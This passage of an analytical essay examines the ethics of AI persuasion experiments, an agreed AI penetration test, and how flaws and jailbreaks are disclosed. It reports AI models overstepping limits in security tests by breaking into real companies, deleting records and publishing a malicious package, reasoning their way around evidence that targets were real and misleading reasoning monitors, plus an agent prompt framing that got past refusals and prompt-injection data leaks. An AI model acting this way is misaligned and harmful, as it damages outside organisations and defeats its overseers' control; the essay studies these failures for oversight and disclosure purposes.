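But the argument fits r/changemyview badly. People post there because they want others to try to change their minds, so they expected persuasion, but they did not know that software had written some of the replies and invented the personal experiences in them. These inventions also made the result harder to interpret, because users might have awarded a delta for a good argument or for a moving story that never happened. The researchers would have learned more about AI's ability to argue if they had told their models not to claim any personal experience.

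Recruited participants can also agree to be deceived within limits. Psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, whose work Swissinfo describes, accept that misinformation studies may need to conceal their exact purpose. They still expect researchers to tell people that they are in a study, get explicit consent to use their data and take steps to avoid harming them. Researchers studying AI persuasion could recruit people to their own discussion forum for three months, warn them that some members may be AI systems, and reveal at the end which ones were. The warning would make some people suspicious, but researchers could measure how much by using a control group that receives the same warning and has no AI members.

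Consent can improve an experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports studies in which software randomly assigned consenting participants to an AI or a human persuader. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop human persuaders from passing off AI text as their own. On Reddit, nobody could be sure that humans wrote the "human" replies or ran the accounts that awarded deltas.

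The team in the furniture shop example could use the same approach to test whether its agent could talk a help-desk employee into revealing a password. The retailer would have to agree, as it would for an agent attacking its network. Its staff could learn at the start of the year that they might receive test messages, and could opt out. The agent would contact only those who stayed in, the test page would discard any password typed into it, and the team would explain the test to each person within a day. The result would be fairly realistic because employees would not know which message was the test.

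Some questions might still require complete secrecy. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told the Washington Post that high social value can justify deception, but that researchers should engage with the communities they study when planning the work. The Zurich researchers did not ask the moderators, who say they would have refused, but a likely refusal is a poor reason not to ask. The researchers could also have used a downloaded copy of the forum, as OpenAI had done to test how persuasive its models were.

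### What the approvals covered

Unlike most research that uses Reddit data, the Zurich draft had an ethics approval to cite. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* mentions a 2021 study in which only 13.9 per cent of such papers contained a term like "institutional review board". The draft would have easily passed an audit that counted these terms. The ethics committee had identified the main problems, but nobody checked whether the researchers had acted on its advice, and according to the moderators, the committee never considered the personalised arguments.

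Having a researcher check each comment was not an adequate safeguard. The researchers said in their defense that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. That test covers the opinion in a comment, so a made-up survivor's story can easily pass it even though the deception is harmful.

The approvals of the other studies were narrower. The IRB found the student trial's simulations low-risk for the 51 volunteers, and two exemptions placed the study by Velez and colleagues in a low-risk category. Neither finding covers people outside the study. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) counts the groups that the Reddit accounts impersonated among those the experiment wronged, along with the forum itself, which depends on members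 trusting one another. Consent from every poster would not have resolved either complaint.

Misuse of the published method also falls largely outside a board's work. Under US federal rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board can therefore approve a phishing study because its participants are safe, without considering whether the paper will help criminals write better phishing emails. Velez and colleagues print their hidden instruction in full, which probably does little harm because it worked poorly. It is harder to decide whether to release a phishing system that matches human experts, and a board's approval of the trial does not settle that question.

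In their draft, the Zurich researchers warned that malicious actors could use persuasive AI to sway public opinion or interfere in elections. They also named their models and explained how they profiled users, chose the best reply and timed its posting. In the part of its response that the moderators quoted, the university weighed the study's insights against risks such as trauma, but did not mention misuse. A competent programmer could have built a similar system without the draft, so the added danger was probably modest. The decision not to publish did little to reduce that danger, because Retraction Watch had downloaded the draft and linked to its own copy once the original was no longer public.

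## Agents on live networks: agreed tests and the break-ins of 2026

Persuasion and phishing studies need consent from the people they try to influence, while a study in which an agent attacks a network first needs consent from the network's owner. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, therefore begin by agreeing which machines they may access. In December 2025, a team from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI published a test of AI agents run under such an agreement. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of organisations that had not consented.

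### An agreed test on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professional testers and seven agents attack the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks held about 8,000 machines that staff and students were using at the time. Each professional received $2,000 and had to work for at least ten hours. Six of the agents already existed, and the team built the seventh, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among sub-agents, and a separate component tries to reproduce each finding before reporting it.

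Each valid flaw earned points for its seriousness and its technical difficulty:

| Tester | Score | Valid findings | Model cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 111.4 | 13 of 13 | |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 95.2 | 9 of 11 | $59 |
| Second-best professional | 90.0 | 8 of 8 | |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 53.2 | 6 of 11 | $18 |
| Best of the existing agents | 38.6 | 4 of 7 | |
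| Lowest-scoring professional | 25.4 | 3 of 3 | |

The version of ARTEMIS that came second overall cost about as much per hour as an average American penetration tester. The version that cost $18 an hour beat only half of the professionals. Neither figure includes the wages of the people who watched the agents. The samples were too small for statistical tests. The university's IT staff knew about the study and let through some actions that they would normally have blocked, so the scores measure how well the agents found flaws, but not whether they could have escaped notice.

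The university gave the researchers permission. Its vulnerability disclosure policy protects testers who follow the rules and forbids destructive actions. The researchers could attack only a listed set of address ranges, which excluded the university's other systems and outside cloud providers. They also ruled out phishing, locking people out of their accounts and anything that could interrupt a service.

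A member of the team watched every agent session live, while someone from the IT department watched the network. The team could stop an agent by ending its program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. Lin and colleagues report that no agent left the agreed networks. The team worked with the IT staff to sort and repair the flaws, and the university had fixed all of them before the paper appeared. The process was easier than most coordinated disclosure because many of the flaws were default passwords, outdated software or careless settings, which the university could correct without waiting for a vendor.

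The study also had IRB approval, which the ethics statement describes only in connection with the ten professionals, who consented to screen recordings and to the publication of anonymised results. The network's users had not joined the study, but the testers found a page listing students' and staff members' home addresses and a directory exposing 27,000 users. The board may have considered these people and decided that the research was not about them, but the statement does not mention this. An auditor would record "IRB approval" for this paper, although the approval, as described, protected only the professionals, and the network's users relied on the university's rules and the people watching the network for protection.

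Two of the existing agents refused the task, while ARTEMIS accepted it with the same underlying models. Lin and colleagues attribute this difference to how ARTEMIS structures and words its instructions. They seem not to have reported the finding to the models' developers, as their ethics statement does not mention doing so.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic also had permission for its tests, but only to attack fictional companies. Irregular, a security firm in San Francisco, builds simulated networks where AI companies test a new model's hacking ability before releasing it. The models run without some of their usual safeguards so that the companies can measure their full ability. In Anthropic's tests, the model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional organisation. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

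On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three of these cases, and the company found the fourth later:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four separate runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
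- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One belonged to a security company, whose other systems the model then entered.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.
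- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity tests that day. It found the three incidents on Friday, contacted Irregular and the three organisations on Monday, and published its notice on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It also told PyPI.

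Anthropic took longer to find the fourth case. An AI agent carried out the first search, which covered 141,006 test runs, and missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September, that it had notified everyone affected.

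The first notifications went out three days after discovery, which is quick, particularly over a weekend, but discovery was slow. The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April, so at least one victim had gone about three months without knowing that its systems were compromised. The January incident went undiscovered for at least six months. Each run had lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so someone watching live would have had plenty of time to stop it.

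The September assessment also corrected the July notice. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models' written reasoning treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Researchers then reran Mythos 5 from several points in the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real. It kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes two faults in the models, recklessness and biased reasoning that favours whatever lets the task continue. The assessment also states that Opus 4.7 deleted records, which the July notice had not mentioned.

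This correction matters to reviewers of such tests because, if the models had simply been misled, closing the connection and rewording the instructions would have been enough. Even the research model that stopped seems to have done so partly by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. A test plan is therefore unsafe if it relies on the agent to notice when it has left the test.

### Meta, Google and the company that ran the tests

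The next case involved Meta. According to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration during one of Irregular's tests that let a model reach the internet and attack a third party's service. Meta promised a report once it had completed its investigation.

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered the protected systems of three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. The Wall Street Journal had reported the incidents first, according to Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant AI companies in late July, so Google had probably known for at least seven weeks before confirming the incidents.

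Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) quotes Google as saying it had "ensured the three entities were made aware", but gives no date for the notification. Google added that the model had stopped once it recognised the companies as real, that it had caused no damage and that its behaviour was not misaligned. Anthropic had taken a similar view of its own models in July but abandoned it after six weeks of study, so a short statement is a weak basis for ruling out misalignment.

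| Case | When it happened | When the AI company learned of it | When it told the victims | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | The earliest in April 2026 | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Meta | Not stated | Late July, according to Irregular | Not stated | 5 or 6 August |
| Google, three companies | May 2026 | Late July, according to Irregular | Not stated | 18 September |

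The date of Meta's disclosure is uncertain because CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* puts it on a Wednesday and ABC News puts it on the Thursday.

Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in August. The post attributes the name clash to human oversight by staff who checked that the fictional company's name was free but missed a little-known website. It also says Irregular waited to publish until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, although Google did not comment for another month.

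The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes several security specialists who found Irregular's postmortem inadequate. The postmortem contains no dates or total number of incidents. It states that the victims were notified, but not by whom or when. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that no outside reader could check any of it. Neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had informed any regulator.

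The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, handled a similar problem more openly. In early August it disclosed that Anthropic and OpenAI models had acted against real people and organisations during its own tests. It named the models, counted the incidents, published when it had detected them and committed to an independent review. It also told the people and platforms concerned. Unlike Irregular's customers, the institute had intended its agents to have internet access.

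### Telling a victim and telling a vendor

These notifications were not coordinated disclosure, which gives a vendor time to repair a product. The victim of an intrusion needs to act at once, because stolen credentials stay usable until their owner cancels them. The victim has to know which systems the agent entered and when, what data it copied or changed, and which passwords to replace. The victim may also have to warn its own customers or a data protection authority, which it can't do until somebody tells it about the break-in. A researcher who reports a flaw is usually doing the vendor a favour, whereas a company that reports its own model's break-in is admitting to something for which the victim might sue.

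The duty to disclose flaws to vendors and the duty to notify victims can arise separately. Anthropic reported that the models in its first three incidents had used basic techniques and no complex vulnerabilities, so there was probably little to disclose to any vendor. Happe and Cito's audit would have scored the disclosure of new flaws as "not applicable", and it has no item for notifying a victim. A paper about these tests could therefore have received a clean score even though outsiders had accessed several organisations' databases.

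If the furniture team's agent strayed from the shop into a payment company's server, the team should stop the run, preserve the logs and call the payment company the same day. It should also tell the retailer, because the attack began with a test the retailer had approved. If the agent had got in through an unknown flaw in commercial software, the team should also report the flaw to the software's maker, but could do so on the usual timetable.

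Victims can be hard to identify. Anthropic contacted three organisations in July, but 15 systems had run the Mythos 5 package. The July notice left out the package's name, which the systems' owners could have used to search their own records. In September, *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter (Hakan, 2026), reported that an outsider had identified the package, apparently about a month earlier. Unlike withholding a victim's name, withholding the name of a malicious package that PyPI has already removed protects hardly anyone.

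### Who could have caught the open connection

Happe and Cito's audit treats any agent that operates over the public internet as possibly needing ethics review. Applied to offensive agents in general, this rule would have sent the university study to a board, which saw it anyway. The rule would probably not have covered the tests at Irregular. Anthropic believed that its agents had no internet connection, so an honest application would have described a sealed network, an invented company and no human participants, and a board would have had good reason to approve it.

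A review board would also have struggled to keep up, because it can take months to answer and Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulated attacks. The board could approve a standing procedure in advance, but somebody else would still have to check each run.

A network engineer could have found the fault in minutes by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine. Anthropic's list of measures that could have prevented the incidents begins with checking every route to the internet. If the connection had been closed, the name clash would have been harmless because the real company's website would have been unreachable.

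Reading the records afterwards is a poor substitute for monitoring a test as it runs. Irregular estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At that rate, a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen records would have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing one. Irregular also points out that a monitor for hostile behaviour raises constant alarms in a test where the model is supposed to attack. But when a network is meant to be sealed, any traffic to an outside address is a warning, however ordinary its content.

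Traffic is also harder to misread as harmless than a model's reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled them too. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught this behaviour.

A contract would have helped engineers tell whether an open connection was a mistake. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and a source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically did have internet access. One side may have thought internet access was normal while the other believed it was impossible. A single document signed by both would not have closed the connection, but it could have settled whether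 the network would be open, who would test it before each run, who would watch the run, and who would call the victims if an agent got out.

A board has more to contribute when internet access is deliberate. In one of the UK institute's cases, an agent invented online identities and used them to press a real person to approve malicious code. A board could have asked beforehand what the agent might do to people it met online, and whether the institute could get the same result with volunteers. A rule requiring review for internet access would have triggered those questions. To cover the Irregular cases as well, the rule would have to require review for any team that could not show a successful isolation test from the day of the run, even if the team intended to seal the network.

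### Review inside the companies

The federal requirement for IRB approval applies to government-funded research, so a company that pays for its own security tests may not need that approval. Neither Anthropic's July notice nor its later account of the changes it made mentions an IRB. The company relies instead on its own staff, outside evaluators it invites, and conditions for its testing partners.

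Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a company-wide security drive that began in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. The drive overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally checked only a sample of records after the runs had finished.

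Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then set conditions for resuming them. Partners that test models with reduced safeguards must verify before every evaluation that the network is sealed, state in the instructions what the model may attack, and monitor each run so they can stop it. The instructions must now forbid internet access instead of stating that there is none. Partners must also confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target may look for another target, as the research model did when it scanned 9,000 addresses.

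These rules resemble the precautions in the university study, and they address the actual fault better than an ordinary ethics application would. But Anthropic wrote them, and its published account doesn't provide for outside checks on partners' compliance. An IRB in the United States must include at least one member with no other connection to the institution, who has less reason to care about a product's release schedule.

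METR provides some of that independence. In May 2026, it published an invited review of part of an Anthropic risk report, after seeing confidential material. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that one type of catastrophic risk was very low. For the break-ins, Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to records and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it.

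That investigation is much closer to an accident inquiry than to ethics review, because it started after the harm. METR could do more for outsiders if it also had the right to inspect a test network before a run and delay the run if it found an open connection.

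## Safeguard bypasses and where to report them

ARTEMIS, the agent that came second in the university test, accepted a task that two other agents running on the same models had refused. Its makers could have told the models' developers how they got past the refusals, but many AI companies would not have treated this as a security report. AI companies disagree about whether a safeguard bypass is a vulnerability, and researchers disagree about which bypasses to report and when to publish them.

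### Why bypasses fit coordinated disclosure poorly

Coordinated disclosure works best when one maker can repair a flaw and send the repair to every user. The programmers of the furniture retailer's shop software can add a check that stops one customer from opening another's order. A language model's refusals come from training, so its developer can't fix a bypass by correcting a line of code. The developer can train the model on the reported bypass or add a filter that screens requests, but a reworded version may still work. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that it keeps such issues out of its bug bounty because they are not standalone faults that it can fix directly.

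Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies overstate this difficulty. Barton-Cooper has found bypasses in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. They say a company can usually close a bypass once it knows about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of bypasses using a few examples. But by combining simple public techniques, one of them found tens to hundreds of universal bypasses, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. With that many, closing bypasses one at a time achieves little unless each fix also stops similar ones.

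A bypass may also work on several companies' models, so a finder who tells only one company leaves the others exposed. A repaired bypass can return when the company trains a new model, unless someone tests for it again. If the company has released a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, a repair will not reach copies that people have already downloaded, so a report can improve only the next release.

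### When a bypass counts as a vulnerability

Piao and colleagues describe two views of AI flaws. On one view, only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks customers' data is a vulnerability whether the attacker aimed it at a database or a language model, and existing disclosure policies already cover it. On the other view, models fail in ways that ordinary software does not, and companies need separate rules for them.

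The first view fits prompt injection well, because the attacker turns the system against the person or company using it. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, and the broken rule belongs to the developer. One of Google's stated reasons for rejecting jailbreak reports is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That reasoning makes sense for a chatbot tricked into writing a rude poem, but much less for an offensive agent, which may break into someone else's systems during the session.

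### A prompt-injection flaw from report to publication

Prompt injection flaws can go through coordinated disclosure much as ordinary flaws do. Capsule Security found that an agent built with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product businesses use to create their own AI agents, could treat text from a form as instructions. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), an attacker outside the business could use this to make the agent email them customer data.

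Capsule reported the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it 52 days later, on 15 January 2026. These dates come from Claw Times, a small news site that drew on reporting by VentureBeat. The CVE catalogue listed the flaw on 22 January with a severity of 7.5 out of 10, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), which reproduces the entry. Capsule published its findings in April. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, is dated 15 April.

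All the usual steps took place, but two worked less well than they would for ordinary software. The catalogue entry's only sentence describes an attacker viewing sensitive information over a network. It doesn't mention forms or prompts, so until April an administrator who read it could not have known which agents to check. The patch was also incomplete. Capsule found that data could still get out afterwards, according to Claw Times. This is a common risk with prompt injection, because blocking one route does not make the model better at distinguishing its owner's instructions from a stranger's text.

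Capsule had found a similar flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product. Salesforce fixed the specific case and made human confirmation the default before an agent acts by email. The confirmation requirement is the more durable change because it limits the damage even when a differently worded attack works on the model.

Microsoft had already fixed a flaw of this kind in 2025. *EchoLeak* (2025) presents it as the first real-world attack on a working AI product that did not require the victim to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 and knew of no customers harmed by attackers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft's rating was the higher of the two, so vendors do not always play down what researchers report.

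### A report that drew only an automatic reply

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal bypass to xAI (now trading as SpaceXAI), the developer of the Grok models. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The company's bounty rules exclude "model issues" and direct them to a safety mailbox. He wrote to that mailbox and received only an automatic reply.

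He had no way to learn whether anyone at the company had read the report. The company did not even tell him that the behaviour was intended, an answer he could have disputed. Microsoft, by contrast, fixed a leak of customer records within two months. The bypass was arguably the more dangerous finding, but the bounty rules sorted reports by type of flaw rather than potential harm.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to such silence, because a future plaintiff could use a company's acknowledgment of a dangerous flaw to show negligence. They offer no evidence that this happened at xAI, where the safety team may simply have been understaffed.

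When a vendor ignores an ordinary flaw, the finder can publish it after a deadline, and users can switch off the faulty feature. Publishing a working bypass of this kind, however, would mainly help people who want chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper instead waited ten months and then described the incident without explaining the technique, which put some pressure on the company at little risk to the public.

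### What AI companies' policies cover

A 2026 USENIX Security study by Piao and colleagues shows how common such exclusions are. They took 264 companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner, covering nine categories such as foundation models and AI coding tools. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines, and found 168 policies. About 40 per cent of the companies pay for reports, 16 per cent accept them without paying, and 8 per cent offer only a contact address. The remaining 36 per cent have no reporting channel.

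Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mention AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant text from these policies into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of the researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages and largely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They also counted how often policies accept or exclude each type of flaw:

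| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept flaws that threaten their customers' data or their own intellectual property, but they tend to refuse flaws that harm outsiders. The study's 27 per cent acceptance rate for jailbreaks comes from a small sample, 3 policies out of 11, and most of the 264 companies never mention jailbreaks. When companies exclude a type of AI flaw, they most often object that it has no demonstrable security impact (eight companies) or that the model is behaving as expected (seven). Five say that nobody can reproduce such flaws reliably, and two say that they cannot patch them.

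A policy that does not mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has patched prompt-injection flaws although its policy does not mention them. The study also lacked access to private bounty programmes, and its record of policy changes ends in August 2025.

A company that supports AI flaw reporting in general may not accept reports of jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues class Google and Meta among nine "active supporters" of AI flaw reports, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that both exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons but received no acknowledgement and found nowhere to describe a method rather than a single bad answer.

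OpenAI and Anthropic pay for bypasses that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted into the company's programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars them from publishing even bypasses the company has already fixed, unless it consents. Neither agreement clearly allows them to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. These terms prevent researchers from setting a publication deadline, which is their main source of influence in coordinated disclosure.

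Anthropic has a much more open channel for reporting bypasses of one of its models, Claude Fable 5, that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they and Anthropic agree on the timing, though Anthropic does not pay. Anthropic opened the channel after the US government suspended access to the model over an alleged cyber bypass, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that outside pressure explains its greater openness more than the severity of the risk does. This is the most useful of these channels for researchers who build offensive agents. Most of these researchers have had nothing comparable, which may partly explain why none of the nine papers with a bypass in Happe and Cito's audit reported it.

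Standards may push more companies to open a reporting channel. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* explains that the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 requires organisations that develop or operate AI systems to publish a disclosure policy. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes and would gain from such a rule, acknowledges that the standard is not itself law. A company could presumably also comply with a policy that excludes jailbreaks.

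### Transluce's policy and the AEF-1 standard

Organisations that test models for a living have begun to write their own rules. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, issued version 1.0 of Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* on 27 August 2026. It treats a finding as a security vulnerability if three conditions hold:

1. The flaw is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
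2. Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm soon, and it would give them meaningful help.
3. A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally tells the developer before publishing most ordinary security flaws and a "small minority" of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks and weaknesses that unlock serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It generally publishes these within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a real effort. It may also warn other companies whose systems could have the same flaw.

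Everything else is a behavioural flaw, such as flattery, manipulation, hate speech or harmful answers to people in distress. Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice of these flaws, considering whether a fix exists, whether the developer would probably make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect or harm the public. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions can hurt people without any attacker, so early publication may help users choose a safer product without helping criminals.

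If OpenAI is right that companies cannot fix universal jailbreaks directly, these bypasses, the most dangerous kind, would not meet the third condition of Transluce's own definition of a security vulnerability. They would meet it only if blocking a known technique counts as a fix, even though new variants will appear. For models with public weights, where even known techniques cannot be blocked, Transluce may withhold dangerous details from the public indefinitely.

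Two other exceptions affect developers more directly. Transluce may skip advance notice for a company that has no reasonable disclosure policy with legal protection for researchers, or that has retaliated against them. This gives companies a reason to adopt such a policy. Transluce may also withhold some of its successful prompts so that it can check whether a fix stops the general technique or only the published examples. A confidentiality agreement with a developer can override Transluce's entire policy, so an evaluator with privileged access may be less free to publish than an outsider.

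Transluce wrote the policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, which obliges evaluators to publish a responsible disclosure policy and follow it. AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. The rest of the standard concerns whether an evaluation deserves trust. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard's minimum conditions as sufficient access to the model, adequate resources, freedom to choose methods and interpret results, and openness about how the evaluators worked.

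SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to write AEF-1, says that it applies the standard by showing developers its reports before publication. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable results. This protects an evaluator's findings better than the bounty agreements do. However, AEF-1 binds only the evaluators who adopt it. It cannot require developers to respond to reports, and a university team that builds an offensive agent has no obligation to follow it.

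### One report for many companies

A finder who wants to warn every affected company currently has to fill in a different form for each. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) announced a proposal by 34 researchers to replace this with a shared system. Finders would complete a standard report covering the model, the flaw, how to reproduce it and the policy it violates. For a harmful output, they would also report how often the prompt succeeds. This rate is a good answer to companies that reject bypasses as irreproducible, because a prompt that works three times in ten is still dangerous when an attacker can try it a hundred times.

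The reports would go to a new centre that would coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, as the CERT Coordination Center does for software flaws. The centre would pass them to model developers, companies that host models, makers of apps built on those models and, where appropriate, government agencies. The public would learn of each flaw after a delay that the centre could adjust.

A working version followed in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which examined 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most asked for the model's name but not its version or how the finder had accessed it, details developers need to reproduce a problem.

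Their own form accepts every kind of flaw and has six required fields. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the finder can download the finished report or have the system send it to chosen developers, databases and coordinators at once.

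FLARE-AI makes reporting easier, but it cannot make a company act on a report. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. They acknowledge that a central store of unrepaired flaws could attract attackers, so FLARE-AI does not keep one. The risk remains with the recipients, because a universal bypass sent to a dozen organisations could leak from any of them.

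### Which bypasses to report

Some researchers favor reporting every bypass. A finder sees only one prompt and a few answers, while the developer can search its records to learn whether anyone is using the same trick. Finders may therefore dismiss something important as familiar. This may have happened with *ADVERSA*, whose findings were not reported to any of the three companies concerned. Longpre and colleagues similarly accept all flaws because a narrow form would exclude some serious cases. But if anyone can produce hundreds of universal bypasses by mixing known techniques, a separate report on each would overwhelm the safety team. One report that explains the technique, with a success rate and a handful of examples, would be far more useful.

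Others would concentrate on severe or general bypasses. Anthropic argues that some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour while others make a model much more dangerous, and it has drafted a severity scale for cyber bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Quartz (2026) lists the scale's four criteria: how much capability a bypass adds, how broad that gain is, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily others could discover the bypass. IT Brief New Zealand explains that a bypass counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is already widely available or greatly reduces the skill, time or money an attack requires. The same bypass can therefore become less serious as public tools improve.

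Such a scale directs attention to the worst cases, but the scores depend heavily on who applies it. When the government suspended access to Fable 5, Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of a worrying narrow bypass that had led to a harmful result. The government evidently took the matter more seriously. Developers have an interest in low scores, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their criteria and let finders appeal to an independent expert.

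The argument for publishing at once adapts the older case for full disclosure to flaws that may never be fixed. If a company cannot repair its model, the argument goes, a 90-day wait only delays telling users about the flaw. This is a strong argument for behavioural flaws, a reasonable one when a company refuses to receive reports, and a weak one for a bypass that gives many people help with serious attacks. Lent and colleagues cite the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure. A bypass needs even less preparation, since anyone can paste it into a chat window.

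These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a finder can announce that a bypass exists before publishing the prompt. Users and policymakers need to know that a model's safeguards fail, how often and for what kinds of request, but they rarely need the working prompt. The best rule is probably to report any bypass that a developer could act on, more urgently if it is severe, and to withhold the exact wording from the public for a fixed period.

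The furniture team's added paragraph would score low on novelty, because people have long told models that a real target is only an exercise. But anyone could use it within minutes, and it got a commercial model to attack a live shop. The team should send the model's developer the exact text, the number of attempts and the share that succeeded. If it has tried the paragraph on other companies' models, it should tell those companies too. The team can describe the tactic in a sentence in its paper straight away and publish the exact wording later.

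### Legal risk for researchers

Looking for a bypass usually means asking a model for things that its developer's terms forbid. The developer can close the researcher's account, and the researcher may fear a lawsuit or prosecution. In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. For instance, a study of whether a model gives dangerous advice may not count as security research.

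Companies can fill part of this gap with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow set rules. HackerOne's version for AI research also commits participating companies to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorised work. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67 per cent of the policies that mention AI flaws and 18 per cent of those that do not, about 54 companies in total, or a fifth of the sample. Even at these companies, the protection may not cover jailbreaks, because a company that puts them out of scope has not clearly authorised anyone to look for them.

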